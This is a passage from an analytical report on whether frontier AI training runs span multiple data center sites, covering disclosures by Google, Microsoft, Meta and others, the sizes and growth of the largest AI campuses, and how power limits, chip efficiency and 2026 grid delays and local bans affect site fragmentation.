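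Both posts seem to describe what Fairwater can do rather than training runs it has completed. The network "enables" sites to work together and "can act" as a virtual supercomputer. Speirs uses the present tense, but in a sentence explaining why Microsoft calls the system a "superfactory". Russinovich, Microsoft's chief technologist for the cloud, says companies need to be able to train across multiple regions, but "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because they hadn't reached Microsoft's scale. He evidently didn't regard long-distance training as routine in late 2025. OpenAI has since confirmed that it trains frontier models on Fairwater supercomputers, but it hasn't described any run that used more than one.

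The network looks fast enough for at least some multi-site pretraining. At a Microsoft conference in May 2025, Guthrie said the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. If one route could carry all of that, the gradient of a model as large as DeepSeek-V4 would cross between sites in less than a tenth of a second. Microsoft also says the network will support training models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". At that rate and 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a 200-trillion-parameter model would take eight seconds to cross at every step, so Microsoft would need a faster network, steps long enough to leave time for the exchange, or a method that synchronizes less often.

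Distance alone is no obstacle, judging by NVIDIA's test between sites almost as far apart, although that test used far fewer chips.

### Meta's Prometheus

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips spread over the buildings and tents of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. Miles of fiber connect the buildings, which Meta says function "as a single machine". Epoch AI estimates the site's current IT power at 471 megawatts.

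Meta used the completed first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, its new frontier model. Lee and colleagues report a goodput above 85% for pretraining and above 90% for reinforcement learning. A single Muse run very probably used several buildings, though they don't say so outright. Meta has run jobs on 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4, and it built Prometheus for such jobs.

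The network also looks designed for this. A layer of large switches connects the buildings. Meta writes that the network inside a building can typically send data to this layer about 4.5 times as fast as the links can carry it. The corresponding ratio between buildings for Llama 4 was 2.8, so the links between Prometheus's buildings have less capacity than Llama 4's did, relative to the traffic that the chips could generate.

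Prometheus may not be entirely on one campus. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a newsletter article, reports that Prometheus also includes rented data center space and cloud capacity nearby. Epoch AI's entry for the site includes rented space within the same business park, so the two sources may cover some of the same buildings. Either way, the distances are local, closer to those between Google's neighboring campuses than to the distance between Microsoft's sites.

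Lee and colleagues also report a measured failure rate for a frontier run, which is rare. The Muse Wonder runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours, and Meta has since improved this to more than 54,000. A run on 100,000 chips would thus be interrupted about every half hour. Meta plans to have roughly a million chips working "in lockstep", and at the improved rate they would be interrupted about every three minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole run for a minute, the run would lose about 30% of its time. Meta will need either hardware that fails less often or software that keeps the healthy chips working when others fail.

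These numbers are also relevant to Google's case for Decoupled DiLoCo. Google assumed in its simulations that every chip fails once a year, or once per 8,760 chip-hours. Meta's interruptions were less than a fifth as frequent. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would be interrupted about as often as 200,000 chips in Google's simulation, and conventional training does much better at that smaller scale. The comparison is rough, because Meta counts interruptions to a job and may leave out failures that the job survived.

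Meta intends to go farther than New Albany. In a speech covered by Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025), Meta vice president Dan Rabinovitsj said the company plans to spread its AI systems over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. This fits with Meta's tests on up to 500 kilometers of fiber, but he presented it as a plan and didn't describe a run.

### Other developers and laboratories

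The information about Anthropic in this record is all second-hand. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all "executing plans" to expand the training of large models from one site to several campuses. Google's own reports confirm that Google was doing so. The statement about Anthropic is a two-year-old account of a plan by an outside firm, which didn't identify a model or site.

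The clearest Chinese case is China Telecom's 175-billion-parameter model. It is one of the few with a stated distance, 120 kilometers, and the company completed the run it described. But China Telecom is a network operator, and it reported how efficiently the chips worked, not how good the finished model was. The run looks more like a demonstration of the network than an effort to produce a model for people to use. The same seems true of the *GeoPipe* demonstration. These results show that Chinese companies have working technology for multi-site training, but not that a leading Chinese developer has pretrained a model across provinces.

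The best-documented long-distance case comes from the US government. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three nuclear security laboratories jointly trained versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. Two of the three, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, are more than 1,000 kilometers apart. Each laboratory trained on its own supercomputers and sent weights to a central server, which combined them.

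This was continued pretraining, in which a finished model learns from more text in the same way as before. The laboratories used scientific papers published after Llama 3's training cutoff and divided them evenly among the three sites. They later moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on proprietary data held at all three sites.

The laboratories split up the work because they can't freely move restricted data, not because of power. They moved the weights instead. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which ordinary connections can handle if the sites don't merge their weights too often. The supercomputers also contain chips from different vendors, and the training software runs on both kinds. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, is from the Llama 3 generation and far from the frontier in 2026,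 although *From Pilots to Production* calls the work "frontier-scale". The work is good evidence that separate institutions can cooperate on training over long distances, but it gives little indication of whether a frontier developer would want to.

### What is still unknown

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. "Not stated" refers to the disclosures described above.

| Case | One training run? | Pretraining? | Distance | Done or possible? |
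|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Ultra (2023) | Yes | Yes | Several sites, distance not stated | Done |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Several data centers, distance not stated | Done |
| Google, a million TPUs (2026) | One training cluster | Not stated | Several sites, distance not stated | Possible |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Several clusters, distance not stated | Done |
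| OpenAI, 75,000 chips (2026) | Yes | Yes | Probably one cluster | Done |
| Microsoft, Fairwater (2025) | One job or many | Both pretraining and other work | About 1,100 km | Possible |
| Meta, Muse on Prometheus (2026) | Very probably | Yes, and reinforcement learning | Buildings in one area | Done |
| Meta, multi-region clusters (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Hundreds of km | Planned |
| China Telecom, 175-billion-parameter model | Yes | Not stated | 120 km | Done, apparently as a test |
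| US nuclear laboratories, Llama 3 (2026) | Yes | Continued pretraining | More than 1,000 km | Done, but not at the frontier |

None of these cases is a single, completed frontier pretraining run across sites that the developer says are hundreds of kilometers apart, which is the combination that would matter most to a monitor. The developers of the frontier runs did not disclose the distances between sites, and the cases with long distances are plans, descriptions of capabilities, or training runs for much smaller models.

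Amazon and SpaceXAI aren't in the table, but this doesn't show that they train at one site, because developers have good commercial reasons not to disclose multi-site runs. Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies had effectively stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going when failures occur, which they considered more important than model design. A developer that had solved training across distant regions would give away an advantage by describing how.

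Indirect evidence is mixed on whether developers have trained frontier models across regions. Microsoft and Meta probably expect to use their links between regions for large jobs, given how much they spend on them, and NVIDIA's test suggests that the synchronous method works at that distance. But Google can combine several campuses within Iowa and Nebraska, and OpenAI's 75,000-chip job needed only a fraction of one large site. Russinovich's remark makes it unlikely that Microsoft had pretrained a frontier model across regions before late 2025, but it doesn't rule out that Google had, and it doesn't cover the year since.

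Reinforcement learning across regions is much more likely to be in use already, since it needs little communication and Microsoft lists it among the workloads for its network. Here too, developers haven't disclosed how much of a model's computing took place at each site. Even for Gemini Ultra, which Google has confirmed was trained at several sites, one site may have held nearly all the chips.

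## How large AI sites are and how large they are planned to be

Companies are building more AI sites, and the largest sites are getting larger. The largest known site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has almost 1.5 million now. This growth suggests that power limits are not yet splitting frontier computing into mid-sized sites. But some developers keep a smaller share of their computing at their largest site than they used to. Several campuses due in 2027 and 2028 would reverse this decline, though most of their capacity hasn't been built yet.

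### The largest sites in operation

These were the five largest operating sites in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026, ranked by IT power.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
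| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more than a gigawatt of IT power, though Abilene has more than a gigawatt of facility power. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are mid-sized (100 to 800 megawatts), but each has more computing capacity than any site in the world had in April 2026.

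The figures change quickly. At the start of November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first by power, with Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta is only weak evidence of which is larger.

Figures for "operating" capacity can also be partly estimates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) traces the site's growth from 103 megawatts in September 2025 to 824 in November 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI counts them as operating from November 1 because Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened.

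### How fast the largest site has grown

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. Small errors in the data could put the true rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Colossus 1, also in Memphis, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle held it at the end of 2025 with 470,000. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each held it too, so the growth doesn't depend on one company.

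Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record has doubled every ten months, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 per year. The gap between the two rates implies that computing per megawatt at the record sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 per year.

The largest site's share of the world's AI chips has at least held steady. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the world's stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, had about 2.5% of that. By the end of March 2026, the stock was about 20 million, and New Carlisle had 3.4%. These estimates are rough and only four months apart, so they can't establish a trend.

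### Sites under construction

Epoch AI also ranks sites by their planned final size. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

| Site | Operating now | Planned IT power | Planned H100-equivalents | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | Second quarter of 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | 2028 |
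| Stargate New Mexico | None | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | None | 1,632 MW | 3.7 million | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million | Early 2027 |

Together these five would have 9.1 gigawatts, of which about 29% is operating. Much of the rest exists only as foundations and cleared land.

Oracle will own the chips at the New Mexico campus, also called Project Jupiter, and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) describes a June 2026 satellite image that shows structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. A permit lists December 2027 as the end of stormwater construction. Epoch AI added a year to be conservative, so the completion date of end of 2028 is its own estimate rather than a promise from the developer.

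The projection of 5.1 million H100-equivalents also depends on a forecast about chips. At today's ratio of about 1,200 per megawatt, the site would have only 2.1 million. The other 3 million come from Epoch AI's assumption that chips will be much more efficient by 2028. The same assumption explains why New Mexico has more planned computing than Fairwater Wisconsin but less planned power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects 2.5 million H100-equivalents for an 857-megawatt site in Texas. That site could have 1.7 times the computing capacity of today's largest, even though its power is barely above the mid-sized range.

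The known plans imply that the largest site will grow more slowly than before. If its size kept doubling every seven months, it would have over 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. The New Mexico site would have less than a third of that, which means doubling about every 14 months from now. Some of the difference may be due to projects that haven't broken ground, because a company can go from empty land to an operating site in under two years. Even with a slowdown, the largest site would more than triple in two years, which is far from fragmentation.

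### The 10-gigawatt lease in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would take about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity at a single campus in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). That is more than six times the IT power of Colossus 2 and about half the combined IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the often-quoted 10 gigawatts refers to energy infrastructure for the site. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, and the build-out will run through 2032.

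The campus is planned to reach 8 gigawatts, but the capacity that is close to certain is much smaller. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028. SB Energy (2026), the SoftBank company that will build and own the campus, says NVIDIA is giving credit support to secure the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the other 3.75. NVIDIA would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of losses if SB Energy had to sell the site, which gives it a strong interest in the project going ahead.

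Pike County has not yet reached a final agreement with SB Energy. A term sheet from Pike County (2026), dated November 18, invites public comment before it does. The term sheet provides for up to 17 buildings, and the annual payments in place of taxes would apply only to those that SB Energy builds.

If SB Energy builds all 17, they will average about 470 megawatts of IT power each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 megawatts for the entire Colossus 1 site, the world's largest in late 2024. Even the first 800 megawatts in Ohio would power the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s if the chips there are as efficient as those projected for New Mexico.

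### Projects that shrank or slipped

OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft is now working with Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene site, on a 900-megawatt site next door. Together the two sites will use about as much power as OpenAI's expanded campus would have, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of a move to smaller sites. Epoch AI lists the two as separate data centers with different chip owners.

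Fairwater Wisconsin is behind its earlier projected schedule, but its planned capacity has not clearly shrunk. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. The current projection is 2.263 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Most of the apparent reduction is probably because the new figure measures IT power, and it is equivalent to between 2.7 and 3.2 gigawatts of facility power. By Microsoft's account, the first phase went well. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports the company's announcement that Fairwater Wisconsin was "fully operational", though the site had about 16% of its planned final capacity at the time.

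In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would reach a million H100-equivalents in October, but the site had only 770,000 in late November. Epoch also projected that QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, would reach 990,000 by mid-November. That would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but it isn't in the top five, so either construction is late or the estimate was too high. Colossus 2 has already passed the 1.1 million projected for it.

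Stargate's smaller sites have had trouble too. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and Epoch AI saw no large-scale construction at the Stargate site there in April. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares the whole project unfavorably with those of OpenAI's competitors. None of these cases involves a developer replacing one large campus with several mid-sized ones because the large one couldn't get power.

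### Mid-sized sites that frontier developers use

Mid-sized sites are still common at the frontier. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have 28% of the total 15.7 gigawatts, and the other 94 average 120 megawatts. Anthropic has used all of Colossus 1, which has 276,000 H100-equivalents, since May 2026. In June, Meta opened a site in Kuna, Idaho, with 170,000 H100-equivalents and one in Jeffersonville, Indiana, with 200,000. Google had 13 operating sites in Epoch AI's June figures, none with more than about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

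Some mid-sized sites are unfinished large sites. Fairwater Wisconsin is mid-sized today but has the largest planned capacity in the database. Abilene was mid-sized until this autumn. Any count of mid-sized sites will include many like these, which provide no evidence about whether developers prefer to stop at that size.

The number of sites in the database is an even worse guide. It rose from 13 to 99 in about a year, mainly because Epoch AI has been looking for more sites.

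### The largest site's share at Google and Meta

A better test is the share of a developer's computing power at its largest site. The table adds up Epoch AI's site-by-site figures from June 2026. The last row for each company is a projection.

| Company and date | Largest site | H100-equivalents there | All tracked sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 | 240,000 at 4 sites | 34% |
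| Google, end of 2025 | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 940,000 at 11 sites | 22% |
| Google, June 2026 | Pryor, Oklahoma | 310,000 | 1.7 million at 13 sites | 18% |
| Google, October 2027 | Goodnight, Texas | 2.0 million | 5.3 million at 17 sites | 38% |
| Meta, January 2026 | Prometheus | 410,000 | 580,000 at 2 sites | 71% |
| Meta, June 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.3 million at 4 sites | 58% |
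| Meta, January 2028 | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 5.5 million at 6 sites | 68% |

Google's computing became more spread out from 2024 to mid-2026, even as Google built larger sites. Its largest site grew almost fourfold, but its total computing grew sevenfold as it added many other sites, so the largest site's share of the total fell.

The largest site's share of Google's total may already have stopped falling. In November, Epoch AI put Pryor at 637,000 H100-equivalents, about double the June figure. If Google's other sites have grown as projected, Pryor now has about a quarter of the total. Goodnight would raise the largest site's share further, and Hyperion would do the same at Meta. Both projected shares are probably too high, because by 2028 each company will have opened sites that it hadn't started building in June 2026.

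OpenAI's Stargate program is heading the other way. In April 2026 Abilene had all of the program's operating capacity in the United States. If OpenAI and its partners finish all seven US sites on Epoch AI's list, New Mexico will be the largest, with 2.2 gigawatts including cooling, but that will be less than a quarter of the total. (The list predates the Ohio lease, which would put most of the program's capacity at one campus if SB Energy built all of it.)

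The result for Google also depends on what counts as one site. Its three Ohio campuses had about 520,000 H100-equivalents in June, and its four in Nebraska and western Iowa had about 510,000. If each group counted as one site, the largest site would have 30% of Google's tracked computing instead of 18%. SemiAnalysis groups them this way, and the top two in its ranking of the largest AI campuses, described in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, are Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. No single Google campus is in Epoch AI's top five. Since Google has trained models across several sites, the regional grouping may be closer to how it uses the chips.

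### What the database misses

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024, and sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

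Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so the half missing from its database is probably more spread out than the half it has found. The database is fairly good evidence about the largest sites but poor evidence about the total number. It also makes each company's largest site look more dominant than it is, because it leaves out older data centers run by Google and Meta.

Epoch AI has less coverage outside the United States and thinks it may have missed a large facility abroad. The Chinese sites it has found are small by American standards. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, and Huawei's in Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

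### Training models or serving users

A site's size doesn't show what its chips are doing. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes Fairwater Wisconsin as built for both training and running models. Colossus 2 has three corporate users, each of which may be training a different model or answering customers' questions.

A training run may use only part of a large site. Abilene has about 50,000 chips per building, so the 75,000-chip pretraining job that OpenAI and others described this year would fill one and a half of its eight buildings. A run can also be larger than any one site. Epoch AI writes that clusters linking several campuses are uncommon and that companies have demonstrated them only below the frontier, but it overlooks Google's account of training Gemini Ultra across several data centers.

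For some sites, even the user is unknown. Epoch AI's June figures list no user for DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site with 473 megawatts of IT power, or for QTS Cedar Rapids, which Epoch expects to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027.

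## Whether power limits and chip efficiency favor many mid-sized sites

Power limits could push the largest training runs onto more than one site before 2030, but more likely onto a few very large sites than many mid-sized ones. A run has to be split only if it outgrows the largest site its developer can use, and so far better chips and bigger power supplies have let sites grow quickly. The grid delays and local bans of 2026 mostly give developers a reason to build elsewhere or build their own power plants. Mid-sized sites are more promising for serving users and for reinforcement learning.

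### How many sites a run needs

A run's compute rate is the total number of operations it takes, divided by how long it lasts. The minimum number of sites is then

number of sites = compute rate ÷ (computing per megawatt × megawatts at the largest site)

Suppose a run uses 500 megawatts of IT power today. At about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is 600,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site has about 1,250 megawatts, so the run needs about 40% of that site's power.

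Four growth rates determine what happens next. The computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training runs are also getting longer, which lowers the compute rate. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that the Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, assumes that they will lengthen by 10% to 20% per year, so the example uses 15%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives 40% per year for the energy efficiency of AI chips. The power of the largest site has grown by a factor of 2.3 per year. Together these give

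yearly growth in the number of sites = 5 ÷ (1.15 × 1.4 × 2.3) ≈ 1.35

The number grows about 2.5-fold over three years, from 0.4 to 1. In late 2029 the run would need 15 gigawatts, almost exactly the capacity of the largest site. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Power the run needs | Largest site | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 GW | 15.2 GW | 1.0 |
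| Training compute grows 4.2-fold per year | 8.9 GW | 15.2 GW | 0.6 |
| Runs don't get longer | 22.8 GW | 15.2 GW | 1.5 |
| Efficiency grows 26% per year | 20.5 GW | 15.2 GW | 1.3 |
| Efficiency grows 52% per year | 11.7 GW | 15.2 GW | 0.8 |
| Largest site grows 1.5-fold per year | 15 GW | 4.2 GW | 3.6 |
| Largest site stops growing | 15 GW | 1.25 GW | 12 |
| No site may exceed 800 megawatts | 15 GW | 0.8 GW | 19 |

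The size of the largest site matters most, and it is also the least believable figure in the first row. A 15-gigawatt site would be nearly twice as large as the one OpenAI plans to lease in Ohio, which won't be finished until 2032. The largest site Epoch AI projects for May 2028 has 2,263 megawatts, which implies growth of only about 1.5-fold per year from now. If that pace continued, the run would need four sites.

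But the run may never get that big. It would use 49 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as existed worldwide in March 2026. Epoch AI also finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold per year, which would make a run in 2029 about 43 times as expensive as one today. EPRI expects training compute growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". If growth slowed to threefold per year, the run would need 3.2 gigawatts in 2029 and fit on a single 4.2-gigawatt site. Whether developers have to split runs therefore depends on whether they run short of money or site power first.

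A developer that can't get enough power could also train for longer, since doubling the duration halves the number of sites needed. Many recent runs have lasted around 100 days, and EPRI cites an estimate that none should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. In principle, a developer could therefore cut the number of sites by a factor of four, but few would want to release a model a year later than their competitors.

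The formula also assumes that a developer can use the largest site in the world, and most can't. Google's largest had about 637,000 H100-equivalents in November, barely enough for the example run, and three companies share Colossus 2. Some developers will have to split their runs well before the formula predicts.

Even so, in most cases where the run needs several sites, those sites aren't mid-sized. If sites grow more slowly, the run would use four sites of up to 4.2 gigawatts each. It would need 19 mid-sized sites only if it couldn't use any site above 800 megawatts, and three of today's sites already exceed that.

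### What more efficient chips change

More efficient chips reduce the need to split a training run of a given size across sites. A run that uses a million H100-equivalents draws about 830 megawatts today. If efficiency grows 40% per year, the same run will draw about 300 megawatts in three years and fit comfortably on one mid-sized site.

The same improvement makes each mid-sized site more powerful. A 300-megawatt site holds 360,000 H100-equivalents now and would hold almost a million in three years, more than Meta's Prometheus has today. This matters for monitoring because more mid-sized sites will be able to train a model that counts as large by today's standards without being connected to other sites.

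The number of sites grows only if the compute rate grows faster than chip efficiency (1.4-fold per year) and site power (2.3-fold per year) combined, which is about 3.2-fold per year. Epoch AI separately measured almost the same growth, 3.3-fold per year, in the record for computing at one site. If training compute grows fivefold per year and runs get 15% longer each year, the compute rate grows 4.3-fold, so the number of sites increases. If training compute grows 4.2-fold, which is EPRI's figure, and runs get 20% longer, the compute rate grows 3.5-fold and the number of sites hardly changes.

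This reasoning treats the demand for computing as independent of efficiency. If a developer is short of power, it will probably run as many chips as its power supply allows, however efficient they are. Its compute rate is then its total power times its efficiency, and efficiency cancels out of the formula:

number of sites = total power ÷ power at the largest site

In that case, better chips lead to a bigger training run at the same sites. EPRI similarly warns that an efficiency breakthrough could speed up the growth of computing instead of slowing the growth of power use. Epoch AI cites Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. EPRI, however, sees the many plans for large data centers as some evidence that power isn't yet the limit. Both could be right, since developers differ in how much power they have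 secured.

The 40% rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports it, and EPRI gives a range of 30% to 60% for a similar estimate based on nine widely used chips. A larger set of 47 chips gives 26%. NVIDIA's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of about 27% per year. EPRI's highest figure, 52%, includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which can happen only once.

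Epoch AI's projections for individual sites imply faster growth in computing per megawatt than any of these averages. It expects Stargate New Mexico to have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, which implies growth of 56% per year from today's level. At 40% per year, the site would have about 4.1 million.

### Reasons to split a run

Epoch AI says developers might want smaller sites in different grid regions, partly because existing power plants have spare capacity in amounts of a few hundred megawatts. The Ohio project supports this, since OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts there to run largely on the local utility's existing equipment, while the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. That first stage is close to the 779 megawatts available at the best of the 23 gas plants in Epoch AI's hypothetical network. The existing grid may well have more places with 800 megawatts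 to spare than places with several gigawatts. But OpenAI and its partners plan to build the missing 7.2 gigawatts of supply in the same place.

Utilities also have a reason to favor smaller sites, because they may never recover the money they spend on power lines for a huge data center if demand for AI falls or the developer goes bankrupt. Epoch AI expects utilities to prefer smaller customers in several regions, whose power they could more easily sell to someone else. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because developers and their partners have begun to take on the risk themselves. SB Energy will pay for all the grid upgrades and new lines that the Ohio campus needs, and NVIDIA is backing the financing.

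The wait for a grid connection does not strongly favor mid-sized sites. According to Epoch AI, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and all 23 sites in its plan exceed 300 megawatts, so they would all face that wait. A 10-gigawatt run would need more than 50 sites to keep each one under 200 megawatts. Developers also seem to have found ways around the wait, since Epoch AI now finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in about two years.

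Large sites can also destabilize the grid. SemiAnalysis explains that voltage and frequency drift when supply and demand don't match from moment to moment. In synchronous training, thousands of chips compute together and then wait for data together, so their power use can rise and fall sharply. (Epoch AI considers training fairly predictable and worries more about the less regular demand from users and research.) Spreading the run across several sites would ease the strain on local power lines. But if all the sites were on the same grid and synchronized at every step, their demand would still rise and fall together, and the total swing would be just as large.

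Transmission lines set a higher limit. Epoch AI reports that the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, which makes a 10-gigawatt campus difficult but doesn't rule out one of 2 or 3 gigawatts. John Ketchum, the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work".

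Finally, a developer that links its sites can keep adding new ones after it has used up the land and power at the first, so it doesn't have to guess years in advance how large its biggest training run will be.

### Reasons to stay on one campus

A single campus is simpler to run. Epoch AI notes that long links can fail, and that saving a run's progress and scheduling its work are more complicated when the chips are far apart. Each site also needs its own permits, construction workers and materials, and the fiber may cross several states with different rules. Companies that already operate data centers around the world are familiar with these problems, but they would face all of them at once in a run spread across 23 sites.

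A single campus also gives a developer more choice of training methods, because it can run any method that works across distant sites and some that don't. OpenAI's lease in Ohio lasts 20 years, and no one knows what kind of communication training will need in 2040. The trends so far conflict. Reinforcement learning needs less communication between sites, while mixture-of-experts models enlarge the gradients that sites have to exchange. A developer that commits to many small sites would be at a disadvantage if communication-heavy methods became important again.

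Epoch AI concludes that companies will secure as much power as they can at each site and turn to decentralized training "when no other option is available." That fits most recent projects, but not Google's. EPRI notes that Jeff Dean, a leader of the Gemini project, said on a podcast that Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several metropolitan areas. At the time, the largest known runs used no more than about 150 megawatts, which a single site can supply. Google already had many campuses and the fiber to connect them, so using several may have been quicker than enlarging one. Other companies with many connected campuses may split runs earlier than Epoch AI expects, while a newer company building on empty land has less reason to.

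### Grid delays and local bans in 2026

Texas provided the biggest test of how grid problems affect AI sites. By August 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than a third of total US generating capacity, so many of the projects will presumably never be built. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states that no project may move forward until the audit is complete, and that the state will refuse to connect any that don't comply with its requirements.

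*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the proposals, and that Governor Abbott's order changed the schedule and added requirements. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) gives ERCOT's target date for finishing. *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (DCD) reports that Abbott also halted new permits pending the audit.

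The order covered all data centers, so dividing a project into smaller sites within Texas would have created more projects to audit without avoiding the order. The delay gave developers a reason to look at other states or at power that doesn't come from the Texas grid.

The pause was also fairly short. Scripps News's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the state's environmental regulators began reviewing permits again in November. In September, the utility commission had softened its new connection rules by dropping a nonrefundable fee and giving projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Later deadlines probably help large projects most, since they take longest to build. OpenAI didn't threaten to leave, at least publicly. In a letter to the state, OpenAI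 (2026) agreed that AI infrastructure should pay its own way and promised to share information about its electricity and water use.

Local bans work differently, because a county can stop data centers altogether. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, DCD reports. Loudoun has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers. A pause there sends new projects to other counties but gives developers no reason to make them smaller.

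Bans are one good reason to split, because a developer with many sites is less exposed to any single local government. Suppose each location has a 5% chance of rejecting a project. A developer with 23 sites has a 69% chance of at least one rejection, but losing an average site would remove only about 4% of its planned computing. A developer with one campus has a 5% chance of losing everything. A company with time to replace a rejected site might reasonably prefer many sites, but one that needs every site for a synchronous run by a fixed date might not.

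### Building power plants and using less at peak times

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the difficulty is getting it to them. A developer can build closer to existing power plants, which often means mid-sized sites, or build its own plant next to the data center.

Building a gas plant on site favors large data centers, because a big plant needs a pipeline and a construction crew whether it serves one building or ten. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power and considered such power a stopgap. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals "still feature fully off-grid power generation". Many of these proposals may never be built, but developers who plan to go off-grid are evidently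 not doing so to build smaller sites.

The same data show developers moving abroad. North America's share of the power in new proposals fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, which the Uptime Institute attributes to more announcements of gigawatt campuses.

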